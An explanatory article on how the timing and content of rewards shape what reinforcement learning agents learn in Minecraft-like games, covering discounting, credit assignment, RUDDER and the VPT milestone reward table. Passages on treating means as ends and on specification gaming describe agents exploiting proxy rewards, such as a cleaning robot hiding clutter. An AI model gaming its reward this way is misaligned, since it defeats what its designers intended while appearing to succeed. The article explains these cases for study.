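# How the timing and content of rewards shape what agents learn in open-world games

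## Rewards, learning agents and open-world games

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error, without it being shown the correct actions. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board games and control robots, and now use the same method to teach language models mathematics and programming.

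Open-world games such as Minecraft are a demanding test of the method because they are long, they let the player do many things, and most of their valuable items take many preparatory steps to obtain. Someone who wants an agent to dig up a diamond has to decide what to reward along the way and when to reward it. These choices change what the agent learns, and sometimes lead to behaviour that nobody intended.

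### The learning loop

An agent in a small survival game might collect wood from trees, use it to make a table, and then stand beside the table with more wood to make a pickaxe. At each step the agent receives its current situation, perhaps as a picture of the nearby ground and of what it is carrying. It chooses an action, such as walking left or striking a tree, using its *policy*, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in that situation. The game then advances one step and returns a new situation and a reward, which the designer might set to 1 for making the pickaxe and 0 for everything else. After a period of play, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy based on what happened, and the loop begins again, often for many millions of steps.

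The quantity that the algorithm tries to increase is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a pickaxe 10 steps away contributes 0.90 to the return, and a pickaxe 100 steps away contributes 0.37. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor keeps the sum finite when play has no fixed end and favours policies that reach the goal sooner. A value that is too low makes the agent greedy, and at zero only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor also implies an assumption about how long the game will last. A value of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of the game ending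 at each step.

Since the agent cannot look up its future return, it has to estimate it. The *value function*, written $V(s)$, is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from situation $s$ if it carries on with its present policy. Standing beside a table with wood in hand should have a high value, and standing in an empty field a low one. The agent improves these estimates with the *prediction error*, the difference between what it expected and what it got:

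$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The prediction error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the current one. Suppose the agent values "carrying wood, no table" at 0.2 and "carrying wood, beside a table" at 0.5. When it places a table, the reward is 0, but the prediction error is 0 + 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2, or about +0.3. Placing the table turned out better than expected, so the algorithm can reinforce it immediately. This only works because the agent has already made a few pickaxes and so attached some value to standing beside a table. Before the first pickaxe, all values and prediction errors are close to zero, apart from noise.

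An algorithm could wait for the actual return from each run instead of using the value function. That return depends on everything that happens later in the run, including luck. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that an estimate built from the next reward and the next value varies less from run to run, which improves learning. However, any errors in the value function carry over into the estimate.

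Many of the agents in later sections learn by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, and PPO uses the prediction errors to estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. PPO then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so, but limits how much an update can improve the training objective by moving the policy away from the old one.

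### Sparse, delayed and dense rewards

A *sparse reward* is zero on almost every step. A *delayed reward* arrives long after the actions that earned it. People often use the two words as if they meant the same, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that they describe different difficulties. (Credit assignment is the job of working out which earlier actions caused a reward.)

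Rewards can be delayed without being sparse. On a farm, an agent that continually plants and harvests saplings may collect a reward every few steps, but each harvest comes from a sapling planted hundreds of steps earlier. The agent's difficulty is matching rewards to the actions that caused them. A reward can also be sparse but immediate, as when only one chest in a field of identical chests gives a reward, and does so the moment the agent opens it. Nearly everything the agent tries makes no difference to its reward, so it has little to learn from. The reward of 1 for the pickaxe comes after long preparation and is both sparse and delayed, which is probably why people confuse the two terms.

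According to the same survey, rewards can be delayed in more than one way. Sometimes an early action leads to a reward only if the right actions follow, as when a player picks up a key and must still find the door. In other cases the outcome is already settled but the reward arrives late, and what the agent does in the meantime is irrelevant. This second kind of delay causes problems for the many algorithms that give most credit to the most recent actions, because they reinforce whatever the agent happened to be doing just before the reward came.

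A *dense reward* gives the agent feedback at many or most steps, for instance a small reward for each step that brings it closer to a tree. This can make a very large difference. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained agents on eight short Minecraft tasks involving animals and monsters, using either a hand-written dense reward or a sparse one alone. With the dense reward, agents milked a cow in 63% of test runs and hunted one down in 48%. With the sparse reward, the figures were 0% and 0.3%. Each average comes from only three training runs, and some of those runs differed widely (the 63% has a spread of 40 points either way), so the exact sizes mean little, but it is hard to doubt that the dense reward helped. The sparse reward did fairly well on only one task, fighting a spider, where agents succeeded 48% of the time, against 88% with the dense reward. A plausible reason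 is that a hostile spider comes to the player, so an agent acting at random will sometimes kill it and learn that this is rewarded. Neither reward got agents above 1% against an enderman, a much tougher monster.

### The two purposes of a reward

The reward a designer chooses defines success and also guides the agent in learning how to achieve it. A reward that does one of these well can do the other badly.

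*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the usual trade-off between sparse and dense rewards. A sparse reward is easy to state accurately (the king is captured, the robot has reached the spot) but hard to learn from. Agents learn faster from a dense reward, but it is harder to get right, and an inaccurate one trains the wrong behaviour. The trade-off is not absolute, because many different rewards share the same best policy and agents learn it faster from some than from others, as Sowerby (2022) points out in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. In Sowerby's tests, which used environments small enough to list every situation in a table, agents learned faster when penalised for each step than when rewarded on arrival.

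An agent can sometimes serve its designer's goal better when it is rewarded mainly for things the designer does not care about. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer cares only about worms eaten. In one version, the bird could not see a worm until it stood on it and had no memory of which corridors it had just searched. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate one about every 170 steps. The researchers then searched for the reward that led to the most worms eaten. The best one gave a small weight to eating and nearly seven times as much to actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place. With that reward, the bird ate a worm every 13 steps. In a related experiment, a bird that could see the worm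 and plan far enough ahead gained nothing from any such addition. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, better learners need less guidance from the reward, so it can stay closer to the designer's actual goal.

An agent may treat a reward meant to help it learn as a goal in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reduces this problem to three situations: a common one with no reward, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and each attempt to leave the common situation has a one in a hundred chance of success. A full round then takes about 102 steps on average and earns a net 19, or roughly 0.19 per step, which is the best any policy can do. Now suppose the designer, hoping to speed up learning, changes the stepping stone's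 reward to +1 per step. Staying there earns 1 per step, while going round through the goal earns about 0.21. An agent that maximises the new reward stays on the stepping stone forever, and under the original reward it gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues chose this example for its sensitivity. It goes so badly wrong only when the goal is slow to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to stay on. Goals in games are often slow to revisit, but whether the stepping stone is easy to stay on depends on the details of the reward. Rewarding every table placed encourages an agent to keep placing tables all over the map, while rewarding only the first does not.

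A reward of this kind is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means earning the reward as written without doing what the designer intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides things under the tables.

### The games

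An open-world game has a large world to explore, many possible goals and no fixed route through them. Most of the games below also generate a new world for each run, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. It has to learn what trees, caves and monsters are useful for, wherever they appear.

**Minecraft** is a three-dimensional game of mining, crafting and building. Fan and colleagues note that it has no set reward or storyline. Most players set their own aims, though the game does have an ending of sorts, in which the player defeats a dragon in a separate realm. Play can last from minutes to years. The game updates 20 times a second, so an agent that acts on every update takes 72,000 steps in an hour. Researchers have to design their own rewards, and they usually reward agents for obtaining the materials and tools that lead from wood to a diamond. Nobody has a good formula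 for rewarding other aims. Fan and colleagues assembled 1,581 tasks whose success a program can check and another 1,560, such as building a haunted house, for which no simple check exists. They wrote dense rewards for only a few of the checkable tasks because of the labour involved.

**Crafter** is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, which Hafner (2021) built for research and introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. The player explores a grid of 64 by 64 cells and must eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters while working towards a diamond. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Making that pickaxe requires a furnace, among other things, the furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires the wooden pickaxe of the running example. A run ends at death or after 10,000 steps. The reward is +1 the first time in a run that the agent unlocks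 each of 22 achievements, plus or minus 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. Hafner calls this reward sparse, though it is less sparse than a single reward for the diamond. In 2021, PPO agents with a million steps of practice averaged a return of 4.2, against 2.1 for random play and 14.3 for human experts. Agents have since scored much higher, and much of the improvement comes from more practice alone. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained PPO for a billion steps on a much faster rewrite of the game. It reached about 90% of the maximum return in 51 minutes on one graphics processor.

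Matthews and colleagues built **Craftax**, a harder successor, on top of that rewrite. It has nine floors, including dungeons and a final battle, and 65 achievements. Successful runs typically take tens of thousands of steps, and one of its creators needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run. The designers first gave +1 for each achievement, as in Crafter, and found that agents stayed out of the dungeons. An agent that went down usually died soon afterwards and lost the rewards it could still have earned above ground, so staying out was sensible under that scheme. The designers then sorted the achievements into four grades worth 1, 3, 5 and 8.

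**NetHack** is a decades-old dungeon game drawn in text characters. The player descends through about fifty floors, retrieves an amulet and then has to "ascend" to win. Death is permanent, and people typically need years of practice before their first win. A winning game takes tens of thousands of turns. Researchers most often reward agents for increasing the game's score, which rises with kills, gold and depth. The score is a proxy reward because an agent can do well on it without coming near the amulet.

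**Pokémon Red** is a 1996 role-playing game for Nintendo's Game Boy. The player catches and trains creatures, wins eight badges from the leaders of local gyms, and then beats a group of champions. A person needs about 25 hours to finish. It is the least open of these games, since the map never changes and the story blocks some roads until the player completes certain tasks, but the player can otherwise wander, fight and backtrack at will. Winning takes too long to be the only reward, so researchers usually reward a mixture of story events, badges, stronger creatures and visits to new places.

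## Why distant rewards teach slowly

An agent that is rewarded only for obtaining a diamond faces three problems, and solving one may not help with the others. It must first find a diamond by chance, since until then it has no reward to learn from. Discounting may then reduce the reward's value for early actions to almost nothing. Finally, the learning algorithm has to determine which of the agent's several thousand actions helped it get the diamond.

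### Finding the reward

Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row, and an agent acting at random gets each one right 1 time in 8. It will complete the task about once in 8¹⁰ tries, or roughly a billion. At 20 actions a second, each try lasts half a second, so the first success takes about 17 years of play on average. Running a thousand copies of the game at once cuts this to about six days, but every further choice the task requires multiplies the wait by at least eight.

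Some of Minecraft's simplest tasks are very hard to complete by chance. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained agents that play with a simulated mouse and keyboard. To take one log from a tree, these agents must choose the attack action 60 times in a row. A random player that attacks half the time would manage this about once in 2⁶⁰ tries, or roughly once in a billion billion.

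Until the agent succeeds, every run returns zero, and better credit assignment cannot help because there is no credit to assign.

### How much discounting removes

Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward 10,000 actions away is multiplied by 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000045. If the diamond is worth 1 and is that far away, an agent that maximises its discounted return would give it up for an immediate reward of 0.0001.

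The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is a convenient summary of how far ahead rewards still matter. For a discount factor γ of 0.999, it is 1,000 actions, or 50 seconds at 20 actions a second. Rewards at the horizon still count for 37% of their value, and those several horizons away hardly count.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Time at 20 actions a second | Weight of a reward 10,000 actions away |
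|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 actions | 5 seconds | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 actions | 50 seconds | 0.000045 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 actions | 8 minutes | 0.37 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 actions | 83 minutes | 0.90 |

Designers often avoid the discount factors at the bottom of the table because a longer horizon brings more future events into every estimate. Many of these are events that the action did not influence, and they add noise. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats the discount factor purely as a way to reduce this noise. In the paper's account, the real goal is the undiscounted sum of rewards, and discounting distorts it by ignoring effects that arrive long after the horizon.

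Discounting depends on how many decisions separate an action from its reward, not how many seconds. If an agent acts 5 times a second instead of 20, the same 10,000 game updates contain 2,500 decisions, and a discount factor of 0.999 leaves 8% of the reward instead of 0.0045%. However, acting less often gives the agent coarser control.

### Carrying credit back through a chain

Switching off discounting isolates the third difficulty. Suppose an agent always moves through five situations in the same order, A to E, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving E. Without discounting, the true value of every situation is 1. The agent's estimates all start at 0.

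After each move, a one-step method adjusts its estimate for the previous situation by a fraction of the prediction error, here one half. On the first run, the estimates for A through D stay at 0 because the situation after each one is also estimated at 0. Only E changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second run, D rises to 0.25 because E's estimate is now 0.5.

| After run | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
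| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Information about the reward moves back one situation per run, and A's estimate changes very little when it first arrives. That estimate takes nine runs to reach half its true value. With a chain of 1,000 situations, it would take 1,999 successful runs, and an agent that seldom reaches the reward has few such runs to learn from.

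This chain is a mild case, since the agent always follows the same path and the wait grows only in proportion to the chain's length. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of one-step updates needed to correct the estimates can grow exponentially with the delay. With neural networks, changing the estimate for one situation also changes it for others that look similar, which can speed up learning or spread errors.

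### A longer reach and more noise

*Eligibility traces* let a single prediction error correct many earlier estimates. The algorithm keeps a number, the trace, for each situation. It raises the trace when the agent visits the situation, and at every step it multiplies the trace by the discount factor and by lambda (λ), a number between 0 and 1. When a prediction error occurs, the algorithm corrects the estimate for each situation in proportion to that situation's trace.

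In the five-situation chain with a lambda of 0.9, the first reward raises E to 0.50, D to 0.45, C to 0.41, B to 0.36 and A to 0.33. The one-step method needs eight runs to raise A that far. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* equivalently describe the lambda method as averaging targets that look one, two, three or more steps ahead before relying on the value function. Each extra step multiplies a target's weight by lambda.

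*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed for policy-gradient methods, applies the same idea to actions. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turns out than what the policy would do on average. GAE estimates it by adding up the prediction errors that follow:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

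At a lambda of 0, only the immediate prediction error counts. At a lambda of 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the actual discounted return minus the value of the starting situation.

Baker and colleagues set lambda to 0.95. With their discount factor of 0.999, each further step multiplies the weight of a prediction error by about 0.949, so the effective range is roughly 20 steps, or one second of Minecraft. A prediction error 100 steps later gets about half a percent of its full weight. To learn from more distant rewards, the agent depends on its value function, which has to pass information back about 20 steps at a time. Information about a reward 1,000 actions away has to be passed back about 50 times to reach the action that earned it.

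Raising lambda to 1 would remove the hops but add a lot of noise. Suppose that an early action adds 1 to the return, and that 100 later events unrelated to the action each add or subtract 1 at random. The return then typically varies by about 10 in either direction. To estimate the action's effect with a standard error half the size of the effect, the agent would have to try the action and the alternative about 800 times each.

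A low lambda avoids most of this noise but inherits the errors in the value function. Schulman and colleagues consider such errors the more serious problem, because more data averages noise away, while a systematic error can lead the agent to a poor policy however long it trains. They found that lambda works best at a much lower setting than the discount factor, probably because lowering it does little harm once the value function is reasonably accurate. Early in a sparse task the value function is nowhere near accurate. (Psychologists call the same difficulty in animals the distal reward problem.)

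### Moving the reward to the actions that earned it

Traces and GAE assign credit by time, giving more to recent actions, while *return redistribution* assigns it by what happened. The best-known version is RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced.

RUDDER uses completed runs, each recorded as situations, actions and a total reward. After each step of a run, a neural network with memory predicts the run's total reward from the steps so far. RUDDER then gives the agent a new reward for each step, equal to the change in that prediction. At the end of the run, it corrects for any remaining error so that the new rewards add up to the original total.

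*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an agent that must take a key and unlock a door to receive a treasure. Suppose the treasure is worth 1, and the network predicts a total reward of 0.1 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has the key and 1 once it opens the door. The agent receives 0.1 at the start, 0.4 for taking the key, 0.5 for opening the door and nothing for the treasure. If it loses the key before reaching the door and the prediction falls to 0, it receives −0.5.

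Every run keeps its original total, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies are unchanged even if the network predicts badly, although learning may then be no faster. The proof concerns undiscounted totals, because with discounting, moving a reward to an earlier step would change how much it counts. If the predictions are perfect, the expected future reward is always zero, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward.

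Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small tasks designed to be hard for the older methods. In one, only the first two of 20 moves matter. With the right pair, the agent loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other pair gains it 50 immediately. In another, the agent can collect small rewards for running away from a bomb or walk up to it for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. Over 100 trials of each task, RUDDER learned significantly faster than one-step methods with traces, and its advantage seemed to grow exponentially with the delay.

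The results on 52 Atari games were much less decisive. Added to PPO, RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and slower on 20. It finished with the higher score on 29 games and the lower on 23, a split close to what chance alone might produce. The researchers picked out four games in which high scores depend on delayed rewards, and there the improvement was considerable. In Bowling, for example, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the game to the actions that steer the ball. The researchers acknowledge that the extra network takes time to train, that it works poorly on very long runs, and that its errors can create misleading rewards. On Atari they had to cut runs into pieces of 500 frames.

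RUDDER also needs successful runs to learn from, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding the reward. Align-RUDDER, the version for Minecraft, gets those runs from human players. Patil and colleagues wanted to use very few runs, and a neural network normally needs many, so they replaced the network with a technique that biologists use to line up related proteins and find the parts they share.

One method first reduced each human run to a sequence of events, using 19 types of change in what the player was carrying. It then lined up the ten shortest runs that ended with a diamond and built a standard sequence from the events that most of them shared in the same order. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in how well its own events match that sequence. In a simple test with a key and a chest, the method picked out the important actions 96% of the time when given between two and ten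 runs, compared with 46% for RUDDER's network.

In Minecraft, Patil and colleagues rewarded the agent only for obtaining a diamond, and their method found 31 intermediate goals by itself. A separate sub-agent learned each stage, first by imitating human players and then with PPO. The complete agent obtained a diamond in 0.1% of runs, which requires each of the 31 stages to succeed about 80% of the time on average. If each stage had a 50% chance, the agent would obtain a diamond only once in about two billion runs. The later stages were the weakest, because fewer human runs included them and the agent could practise them only after completing all the earlier ones.

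As far as Patil and colleagues knew in 2020, this was the first diamond from a system that had also learned its own intermediate goals. Later agents have obtained diamonds far more often, using milestone rewards or starting from much more human play. Align-RUDDER assumes that the human players followed the same strategy, which is a limitation in open-world games. If their runs have no events in common, the whole reward goes back to the end of the run.

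*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several simpler forms of redistribution that followed. One fits a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the run's total. Another spreads the total evenly over all the steps. A third fits the total using a random selection of steps, as a compromise between accuracy and effort.

Much of the recent work concerns language models that act as agents, for instance by browsing the web or writing software. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, collected 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 on assigning credit in language models. Common methods give every action in a run the same credit. If a run fails because of one wrong move on the third turn, the dozens of correct moves after it receive the same penalty. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026)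 introduces a method that revises the value of each step once the outcome is known. The method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the mixture of existing credit estimates according to the probability the model assigned to its own outputs.

Zhang also proves that if an experimenter can restore exactly the same situation, try two different actions and continue in the same way after each, the average difference in reward is an unbiased measure of how much the choice mattered. It can be impossible to tell from a written record alone even whether an action helped or hurt. Experimenters can often restore a situation in a game by saving and reloading, which they cannot do with a live website.

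### Prerequisites that earn nothing

Researchers often measure how hard a task is by how rarely it gives a reward. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) argue that this measure misses what makes many tasks hard. They define reward density as the share of possible transitions between situations that give more than the default reward, normally zero. A task is sparse if its density is far below 1.

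The first experiment uses a small grid with 101 possible transitions, three of which lead to the exit and give a reward. Removing up to four unrewarded transitions raised the share that give a reward from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%, but an agent moving at random then found the exit less often. A task can therefore become harder even as its rewards become denser. The experiment is weak evidence of how much density usually matters, because the density barely changed and the removed transitions were useful routes.

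Molinghen and Lenaerts propose looking at bottlenecks instead. A bottleneck is a smallest possible set of transitions that an agent cannot avoid on its way from the start to the goal. It has *zero-incentive dynamics* if none of those transitions gives a reward. For example, if a designer rewards only the pickaxe, placing the table is an unrewarded bottleneck.

Molinghen and Lenaerts tested the idea in a game where four agents must get past three coloured lasers to reach an exit. An agent can safely block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but a laser of another colour kills it. The agents earn 1 point for collecting a gem or leaving through the exit, lose 1 for dying, and get nothing for passing a laser. They trained five algorithms for 4 million steps, with 16 runs of each. None learned to complete the task, including two designed to discover intermediate goals on their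 own. When they added a reward for crossing each laser, all five succeeded.

In another experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts isolated the effect of delay. They used a smaller map with two lasers, where a game lasted at most 28 steps, and rewarded each crossing either immediately or one to four steps later, with 30 training runs for each delay. The number of rewards was the same in every version, but the agents learned better policies the sooner the reward followed the crossing.

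The delay experiment is the stronger evidence, since only the timing changed. It supports the claim that a reward's position can matter when its frequency doesn't. It is less clear how far this applies to other agents. These agents used deep Q-learning, which in its standard form makes one-step updates like those in the chain. A method with longer traces might cope better with a four-step delay. The game also requires several agents to cooperate, which is hard in itself. A single Minecraft player has to make a table before a pickaxe but doesn't have to rely on three others to act at the right moment.

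### When a sparse reward is enough

An agent can learn well from a sparse reward if it already succeeds some of the time. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a clear contrast in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, though their model generates videos rather than playing games. It receives a picture of a puzzle and produces a video of the solution. After the model had learned from videos of correct solutions, the researchers trained it further with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else.

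On mazes, the model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle in which the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't cross, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

The training method explains much of the difference. The model attempts each puzzle 16 times, and the method reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 66%, nearly every group contains both successes and failures. At 2.4%, about two groups in three would contain no success if every puzzle were equally hard. But the successes probably come mostly from a few easy puzzles, in which case the model would get no useful signal from the hard ones.

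Zhu and colleagues also tried a dense reward that gives partial credit for things like connected paths and covering more of the grid. It raised the success rate on FlowFree, where success was rare, to 7.9%. On mazes, where success was already common, the rate was 72.2%, no better than with the sparse reward.

This suggests another way to deal with a distant reward, which is to start with an agent that sometimes reaches it. Training first on human play or on easier versions of the task can produce such an agent. The designer can then keep the sparse reward.

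A good reason to keep a sparse reward is that it is easier to specify correctly. A program can check whether the player has a diamond, but deciding what a torch or a step towards a cave is worth requires judgement, and the answer may differ from one world to the next. A sparse reward can still be wrong if the check has a loophole, but there are fewer places to make a mistake.

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a language model trained to serve airline customers. The model's success rate rose from 58% to 68% when it was rewarded only for resolving the customer's request. When the researchers added per-turn rewards that seemed sensible, such as 0.3 for looking up information, the success rate was 54%. Looking up information was as common in failed conversations as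 in successful ones, so rewarding it did not help distinguish the two.

The 14-point gap overstates the harm done by dense rewards, because Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of it to a lower learning rate in that run. The remaining 4 points or so are too few to distinguish from chance in a test of 200 conversations. An earlier run with a sparse reward and a simpler algorithm also ended at 54%, so sparse rewards did not guarantee success either. After analysing 5,952 training conversations, the researchers set the reward for looking things up to zero and penalised unnecessary changes to bookings. With this recalibrated dense reward, the agent succeeded in 69.5% of test conversations, three more out of 200 than with the sparse reward in the original comparison.

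## Milestone rewards on the way to a diamond

A *milestone reward* is a reward for reaching an intermediate achievement, such as crafting a tool. It helps because the agent no longer has to complete the whole task by luck before it learns anything. In the earlier example of ten correct choices in a row, each with a 1 in 8 chance, random play needs about a billion tries to complete the sequence. If a reward follows every correct choice, and the agent learns to repeat whatever earned it, each new step takes about eight tries to find. All ten then take about 80, because the tries for each step add up instead of multiplying. Real agents need far more than 80 tries, since they need many successes to learn a step and sometimes forget old steps while learning new ones.

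### The VPT reward table

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) project aimed to train an agent to craft a diamond pickaxe, one step beyond obtaining diamonds, within 10 minutes of starting in a new world. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. Baker and colleagues chose which items to reward by working backwards from the pickaxe. It requires three diamonds and two sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on back to logs. They also rewarded collecting coal, torches and a few extra logs, which they expected to be useful.

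| Item | Number rewarded | Points each | Points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
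| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | 8 for the first three |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | 8 for the first |

The caps stop an agent from earning unlimited reward by collecting easy items. Without them, it would earn as much for 32 logs as for an iron pickaxe. Baker and colleagues left diamonds and diamond pickaxes uncapped so that an agent would keep pursuing them after its first success.

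They also sorted the items into four tiers, with base rewards of 1 for wood and stone items, 2 for those that need coal, 4 for those that need iron, and 8 for diamond, so later items are generally worth more. They then divided each item's base reward by how many of that item could earn a reward. If every plank earned a full point, 20 planks would be worth 20 times as much as a crafting table, and an agent might concentrate on planks and neglect the table.

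An agent that collects every milestone reward before the diamonds earns 24 points: 8 for wood and stone, 4 for coal and torches, and 12 for iron. Three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe bring the total to 40.

Some of the researchers' guesses about what would help were wrong. The trained agent rarely collected the spare logs, placed its torches or burned coal as fuel. It could earn 4 of the first 24 points by obtaining coal and torches, whether or not it used them.

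### The same rewards from different starting points

Baker and colleagues kept the reward table fixed and varied what the agent could do at the start. Their main starting point was a *behavioural prior*, the habits a model has before reward training. The model learned these habits from videos of people playing.

The researchers gathered about 70,000 hours of usable video from the internet. Videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so they paid contractors to play while a program recorded their keyboard and mouse. A first model learned to infer actions from video using 1,962 hours of these recordings. It then labelled the internet videos with actions, and a second model learned to imitate the players in them. Before receiving any reward, this second model could chop down trees and made a crafting table about once every five hours of play, while the contractors made more than five an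 hour.

Another version, the *early-game model*, was trained further on videos with descriptions such as "new world". Baker and colleagues say this taught it no new behaviours, but the model made two and a half times as many crafting tables as before.

| Starting point | Average score | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | almost 0 | the occasional stick, from breaking leaves |
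| Video-trained model | about 13 | items up to iron ore and the furnace |
| Early-game model | about 25 | an iron pickaxe in over 80% of runs, a diamond in almost 20%, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Early-game model, free to drift from its prior | stalled early | logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The agent in the first row, which started with random actions, never learned to collect logs reliably, although the first log was worth an eighth of a point and was only seconds away. Milestones shorten the search, but the first one must still be within reach of what the agent already does. The first log was out of reach for this agent because it played with a mouse and keyboard and needed 60 attack actions in a row to collect one.

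The video-trained model stalled at a later point for a similar reason. An agent that never smelts an iron ingot can earn at most 16 points, and this one averaged about 13. Baker and colleagues think the model was so unlikely to smelt iron by itself, even when it had the ore and a furnace, that the reward had nothing to reinforce. The early-game model got past this point.

Its average score of 25 is just above the 24 points available before diamonds, but fewer than one run in five found a diamond. The average is that high because rewards for diamonds had no cap, and the runs that found them must often have found several.

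Baker and colleagues also asked people to make a diamond pickaxe, and these players obtained an iron pickaxe in 57% of runs, a diamond in 15% and the diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent obtained the first two more often and the diamond pickaxe much less often. When people found a diamond, they went on to make the pickaxe about four times in five, compared with roughly one in eight for the agent. Lack of practice is a more likely reason for this gap than the reward, because an agent can only practise the last step in the rare runs where it gets that far, and the pickaxe was worth as much as three diamonds.

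Each result comes from a single training run of about 1.4 million games, or 27 years of play, but the differences between the starting points are too large for the lack of repeat runs to matter much. It matters more that Baker and colleagues never compared the reward table with a simpler one under the same conditions. In preliminary experiments they gave every item a total of 1 point, with no higher tiers, and an agent starting from the early-game model still showed signs of learning to smelt iron. Those experiments also differed in other settings, so it is hard to say how much the tiers contributed.

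### Keeping skills that have not paid yet

The last row of the table concerns forgetting. A model trained on videos of people using furnaces may have some ability to smelt iron, but it gets no reward for smelting until it has ore, fuel and a furnace. Until then, training on the first few milestones keeps changing the network, which can erase the skill before the agent can use it.

To prevent this, Baker and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the behavioural prior:

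$$L = \rho \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{prior}}, \pi_{\text{agent}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from those of the original video-trained model, and is zero when they match. The coefficient ρ sets the strength of the penalty. It started at 0.2 and shrank slightly after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending near 0.03. The agent therefore stayed close to human habits at first and later had more freedom to pursue the reward.

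The penalty also changed how the agent explored. Designers often add a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, so that an agent with no reason to prefer one action tries them all. In Minecraft this mostly produces aimless twitching. With the penalty, such an agent does what a human player would probably do next, which is much more likely to lead to the next milestone.

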